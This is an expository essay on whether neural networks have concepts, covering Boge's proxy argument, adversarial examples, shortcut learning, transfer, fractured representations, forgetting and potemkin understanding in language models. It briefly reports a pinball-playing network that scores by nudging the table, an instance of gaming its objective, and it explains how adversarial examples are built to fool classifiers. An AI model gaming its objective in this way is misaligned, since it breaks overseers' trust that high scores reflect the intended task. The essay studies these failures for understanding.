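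It is a mild instance, however, because a few sessions of study could narrow the gap. The grandmasters learned from well-chosen examples, without any explanation from AlphaZero. This counts against Boge's suggestion that we would be stuck unless a network could communicate. But a concept lets a person do more than choose better moves. A grandmaster might sort the new positions correctly without being able to say what they share or combine it with the rest of what they know about chess. If so, they would have gained some of AlphaZero's skill without the understanding that Boge thinks science needs.

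The method also favoured concepts that can be taught. Schut and colleagues kept only the directions from which another network could learn, and then showed people examples of those. If AlphaZero has concepts that fit Boge's description better, they are probably among the ones this filter excluded.

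## Do the features still do a concept's work when the task changes?

The patterns in AlphaZero's chess network help it play chess, the only thing it learned to do. Boge argues that networks have proxies rather than concepts because of how their features fail when the task changes. A person's concept of a bed or a panda survives small changes in what they see and grows as they learn more. Boge thinks a network's features fail in ways that reveal missing connections, or connections to things without meaning. He cites odd flaws in generated pictures, alterations that defeat image classifiers, and the fact that training serves one fixed objective.

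### Beds and violet smudges

Bau and colleagues, who switched curtains and doors on and off in image generators, found that the generators also drew things that don't belong in any room, such as vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges. The researchers traced these flaws to particular units, and ablating the units improved the pictures.

Someone who learned what bedrooms contain would not connect beds with violet smudges. Boge doubts that anything has meaning for the network if the smudges mean as much to it as the beds do. He considers it more plausible that the network learned which groups of pixels occur together. He thinks that crediting it with a concept of greyish-violet smudges would stretch the word "concept" too far.

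This argument depends on a link between the network's state for beds and whatever produces the smudges, and it isn't enough that beds and smudges appear in the same picture. Someone who sees zigzag lines across the bedroom during a migraine doesn't have zigzags in their concept of a bed. The repair also suggests that the two were separate, since removing the smudge units improved the pictures without removing the furniture. A more direct test would be to activate the units for beds and see whether smudges appear too.

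Boge has a stronger point about how the researchers made the repair. They switched units off from outside the network, whereas a person who had somehow come to expect smudges in bedrooms could unlearn that expectation and keep the rest of the concept.

### The panda and the gibbon

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet classified correctly. (GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car unit.) They added a faint pattern that looks like noise, and the network classified the result as a gibbon, with more confidence than it had shown for the panda. The two images look the same to people. An input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it is called an adversarial example.

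The pattern isn't random. Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. To make an adversarial example, the researchers kept the weights fixed and calculated the slope with respect to each pixel value instead. They then moved every value by a small step ε in whichever direction raised the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂loss/∂x)

Many tiny changes can have a large effect if they all push the same way. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.005, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative, raises the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.02.

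A network can learn to resist such changes if its training includes altered pictures with the correct labels. But Boge cites Kang and colleagues (2019), who found that networks trained this way still tended to fail on other kinds of alteration, such as simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow wasn't generally more likely to cause mistakes, although it hides more of the object from a person. Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for pictures whose activations in a hidden layer were unlike those of the training pictures. The networks classified these pictures correctly, but slightly shifting and rescaling the pixel values was enough to turn them into adversarial examples.

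Boge compares this with an imaginary version of Alex the parrot who recognises a yellow ellipse as round but fails when the ellipse is made slightly longer and darker. We would conclude that this Alex had grouped certain stimuli together without having a concept of roundness.

The snow result supports Boge best. People who misidentify animals because they can't see them properly should make more mistakes as visibility gets worse. When a network's mistakes don't follow this pattern, it is probably relying on something other than what people see.

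However, all of these classifiers date from before 2020. They show one way a network can fail, but not how often vision models from 2026 fail this way. Newer models were trained on far more images, often together with text.

### Wolves in the snow

Some failures happen without an attacker. Freiesleben mentions that a network could learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. This is the Clever Hans problem, since snow is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

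Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people. They calculated how much each part of the screen contributed to its decisions and found that the flippers didn't matter. The network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table to make the ball cross it repeatedly. A real pinball machine would soon have registered a tilt and ended the game. Boge describes the network as having a faulty proxy for pinball that treats it as mostly a game of nudging. He also cites Cameron Buckner's observation that human players might exploit the same trick, which is a perfectly good way to score points in the video game.

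The data partly explain these failures. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, "animal in snow" fits the labels as well as "wolf" does. More varied photographs often solve the problem. A person who had seen wolves only in snow would still avoid the mistake, because they know that an animal doesn't change species when it walks onto grass. The network lacks that connection, and Boge's argument is strongest on such connections.

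### Are the misleading patterns real?

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explained adversarial examples differently. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that do predict the right answer but that people ignore. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which helps to separate sweaters from shoes in new photographs as well as in the training data. People don't rely on it, probably because other cues are more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance.

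In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a network misclassified them, mistaking a dog for a cat, for example. They labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. The new network still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained something also found in photographs of real cats.

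On this reading, the altered panda photograph may contain a pattern typical of gibbons, which the network correctly detects. Its mistake is to let that pattern outweigh everything else. Freiesleben similarly says that the animal's shape should overrule its texture. He adds that networks often fail to learn what causes what. In one study of adversarial examples, buying a bird could make someone eligible for a loan. People with more pets may be more likely to repay loans, but getting another pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

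Other researchers have questioned whether the errors are as strange as they look. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often predict which wrong label a network would give to an adversarial example. Buckner points out that a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "a panda with something odd about it". Boge replies that these experiments cover only a selection of adversarial examples, in which the network's responses still partly match what people see.

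His reply is partly fair, because predicting some errors doesn't explain the rest. But he accepts that networks find real patterns that people can't recognise, since his Actually Smart Hans problem depends on it. He just thinks it is contrived to say the network has an alien concept. That seems right for sweater texture if the network uses it only to choose a label. If the network also used the same state to infer that something is warm, or to draw a sweater, the description would be much less contrived. We can't tell from adversarial examples alone which of these a network can do.

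### Features that carry over

In transfer learning, engineers reuse part of a trained network for another task. They might take ResNet50, trained to classify everyday photographs, and replace its last layer with one that distinguishes five kinds of tumour. The layer below has 2,048 units, so the new layer needs only about 10,000 weights, compared with more than 20 million in the whole network. Engineers can train only the new layer or adjust the earlier layers too.

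The method works well even with little data. Freiesleben concludes that networks can't have learned only accidents of their training data, because those wouldn't help with a new task. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the Clever Hans problem, since a network that relied only on the snow behind wolves would be useless on images of tumours.

But a feature can be useful without being a concept. Detectors for edges and textures help with almost any picture, and Chizat and colleagues found that even random features can support fairly accurate classification. To show that a particular concept carries over, researchers need to test the same internal state in different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, which changed its answers to several kinds of question.

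Features can also fail to transfer. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but made poor use of the Newtonian quantities when it had to learn about forces. Researchers therefore have to test transfer separately for each feature and each pair of tasks.

### One objective, many tasks

Boge expects such failures because a network's training minimises a single loss. He doubts that a network trained on one objective could enrich its features the way biology students enrich their concept of epigenetics. He accepts that a loss can combine several terms, such as accuracy and a penalty on large weights, but says training on such a loss is nothing like practising arithmetic and then learning the guitar.

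For a language model, the comparison with arithmetic and guitars is less favourable to Boge. Its loss is an average over an enormous variety of texts:

loss = 0.01 × (loss on arithmetic) + 0.01 × (loss on guitar lessons) + …

Training minimises a single number, the model's prediction error, and to make it small the model must get better at predicting text about both maths and music. If knowing about fractions helps it predict a passage about the length of guitar strings, training reinforces that connection.

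Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that we can infer little about a network's mechanisms from the simple objective it was trained on. They describe a case of grokking, in which a network seemed for a long time only to memorise its training data, then abruptly began to do well on new examples. By some measures, its internal workings also became simpler. The training objective was the same throughout. A single objective can therefore lead to a general solution, but it doesn't guarantee one, because memorisation also kept the training loss low.

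Boge conceded that systems with several kinds of input might make it "a lot more defensible" to attribute concepts to networks. General-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 handle pictures as well as text, and developers usually train them further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers. A single loss is therefore no longer a good reason to expect narrow features in these models, though that expectation is still reasonable for a network that only predicts orbits. This doesn't settle whether training on a wide range of tasks produces one well-connected state for each concept or many separate ones.

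### A skull whose mouth opens

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that conventional training often produces fractured representations, in which a network handles a single idea, such as how to add, with different mechanisms in different contexts. They call a representation entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background.

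The researchers compared networks that draw the same picture but have different histories. Each network takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture. The researchers can also draw a picture of each hidden unit by colouring every point according to the unit's activation.

One set of networks came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people chose pictures they liked and the program produced variations on them. The small networks grew over many generations, and one eventually drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network without changing what it computed. They then trained another network by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

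Both networks succeeded, but they worked differently inside. The Picbreeder network's units often corresponded to sensible parts or symmetries, and gradually changing one of its weights made the skull's mouth open smoothly. The trained network's units looked like disorganised patchworks, and changing its weights mostly distorted the picture.

This clearly shows that a network can produce perfect output without being well organised inside. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because the two networks had different histories as well as different training methods. The trained network had only one picture to reproduce, so being able to open the mouth never helped it. The Picbreeder network descended from others that had drawn many pictures, and people had chosen among the variations. A network that drew thousands of skulls might well have developed an internal state for the mouth.

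Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as an analogy for large models and say that fracture may be limiting those models too, but they don't claim that every network trained by gradient descent must be fractured. Some results from language models also suggest fracture. Claude, for instance, held information about the language of a Spanish passage in more than one form. But the experiments that exchanged countries suggest that some states are shared across tasks, so a large model may be unified in some respects and fractured in others.

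### Can a network revise what it has learned?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after its release, but the model can still use a correction it receives during a conversation. If a user explains that "dax" means a red, round object, the model can use the word in that sense for as long as the explanation is part of its input. After that, someone has to supply the explanation again.

This limits how a model's concepts can grow, but it isn't a reason to deny that the model has any. People with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories but can still recognise dogs and reason about them.

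More training can change a model permanently, at the risk of damaging what it already knows. This is catastrophic forgetting, and researchers usually try to prevent it by changing the training method. Two of Kumar's co-authors think that fractured representations are part of the cause. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, begin with a simple function, y = |x|, which turns −3 into 3 and leaves 3 as it is. Two small networks, made up here for illustration, can both calculate it:

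Network A: y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

Network B: y = a × ReLU(x) + b × x, with a = 2 and b = −1

Suppose k, a and b can change, and we train both networks to double their outputs, using only positive inputs. Training raises k to 2 in network A, so its output for −3 also doubles, from 3 to 6. In network B, a and b affect positive inputs equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.5. The output for 3 is now 6, as required, but the output for −3 has fallen from 3 to 1.5. Network A uses one mechanism for positive and negative inputs, so a change learned on one carries over sensibly to the other, whereas training network B on positive inputs has made its outputs for negative inputs worse.

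Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a variation like this and then back to the original, using only part of the input range. Then they measured how well the networks still performed on the rest. In this task and in one with pictures, the unified networks forgot substantially less than those trained from scratch. Forgetting also decreased when they trained new networks to imitate the unified representations.

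A unified network resists forgetting only if the new examples fit the way it has organised its knowledge, and even then too large a step can break it. The unified networks were also small, and the researchers either built them by hand or took them from Picbreeder. Lehman and Stanley's account of why some features are hard to revise is therefore plausible, but not established for large language models.

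Someone who learns that whales are mammals should revise their beliefs about whether whales breathe air and feed their young milk, but not about how large whales are. If a system changes only its answer to the question it was trained on, it has learned a fact without revising a concept.

### Defining a rhyme scheme and getting it wrong

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. It then recognised, when asked, that the words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a good score on a test designed for people can create an illusion of understanding.

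"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so a few questions can be enough to identify who understands them. A minimal set of such questions is a "keystone". A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but its f differs from f* on other texts. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

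The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as initial evidence that a model understood a concept, and 94.2 per cent of the models' definitions were correct. Each model then had to sort examples of the concept from non-examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In a further test, the model wrote an example or a non-example and then judged, in a separate query, whether the concept applied to it.

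The published error rates for sorting and self-contradiction are doubled, so 1 means no better than guessing. The table halves them to give ordinary error rates.

| Model | Wrong when sorting (%) | Wrong when writing (%) | Wrong when editing (%) | Contradicted its own example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
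| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |

Except in the last column, the table counts only concepts that the model defined correctly. When the keystone also required some correct sorting, it predicted success on further examples only slightly better.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either. It also criticises the study for having no human comparison group, and suggests that the researchers may have doubled the rates to make them look bigger. The post's own table wrongly halves the rates for writing and editing, although the researchers had doubled only those for sorting. But its main complaint, about the missing comparison group, is justified. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood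 the concept would make, but they didn't test this by giving people the same tasks.

Consistency in one kind of task didn't carry over to another. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through problems step by step before answering, rarely contradicted its own examples, yet it was worse than DeepSeek-V3 at editing. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contradicted its own examples only 1.5 per cent of the time. In a second test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini's grading was wrong by its own standards in about a third of cases.

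These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested a related ability by having Claude Opus repeatedly attack definitions with counterexamples and then repair them. The definitions didn't steadily improve. The requirement that an expert must understand principles, not just facts, appeared and disappeared about four times in each series of repairs. By contrast, giving up resentment remained part of the definition of forgiving in almost every series. The study suggests that some concepts may simply be hard to define. It doesn't compare definition with use, so it leaves open whether the gap that Mancoridis and colleagues found has closed.

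### Which mistakes count against having a concept?

People's mistakes about a concept often have a common source. Mancoridis and colleagues imagine someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables. This person will define haiku incorrectly, write haiku with too many syllables and accept the same mistake in other people's poems. Correcting that one belief should fix all three mistakes. But if a model defines haiku correctly, writes one with eight syllables in the middle line and then writes another with six, no single false belief about haiku explains its mistakes.

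But people also make scattered mistakes. Someone who understands multiplication may still get 17 × 24 wrong, and then notice the error on checking. GPT-4o's failed rhyme looks rather like this, since the model recognised that the words didn't rhyme. Poets also write bad rhymes and cross them out, though Mancoridis and colleagues count this combination as one that no person would produce. Letting the model revise its poem would be more revealing. If it could then find a rhyme, the failure would be a slip in applying the concept. If it kept offering words that it recognised didn't rhyme, we would have better evidence that its ability to judge rhymes isn't connected to its ability to produce them.

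A more specific explanation may also be that language models process tokens, not sounds. Someone who had only read about rhyme might make similar mistakes, because they would have part of the concept but lack the part that depends on hearing.

Mistakes are stronger evidence against a system having a concept if they depend on something unrelated to the property. Fog makes a dog harder to recognise because it hides the dog, but the pattern on the panda photograph hides nothing. Mistakes are also stronger evidence if correcting the system in one task leaves the same mistake in all the others.

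We can test whether failures on different tasks have a common source by checking whether they involve the same concepts. Suppose a model that can define 100 concepts fails to write an example for 40 of them and fails to sort examples for 30. If the failures are unrelated, about 12 concepts will be in both groups. If the model lacks certain concepts, the overlap should be closer to 30. People with Alzheimer's disease similarly tend to miss the same items in different tasks. A large overlap would be evidence that the model lacks the concepts in both groups, but not that it lacks the others.

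An overlap of only 12 would be harder to interpret. The model might have the concepts but be bad at writing and sorting in general, or it might handle the two tasks with separate mechanisms, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. To decide between these explanations, researchers could find the state the model uses when it sorts haiku, ablate it, and see whether the model gets worse at writing them too.
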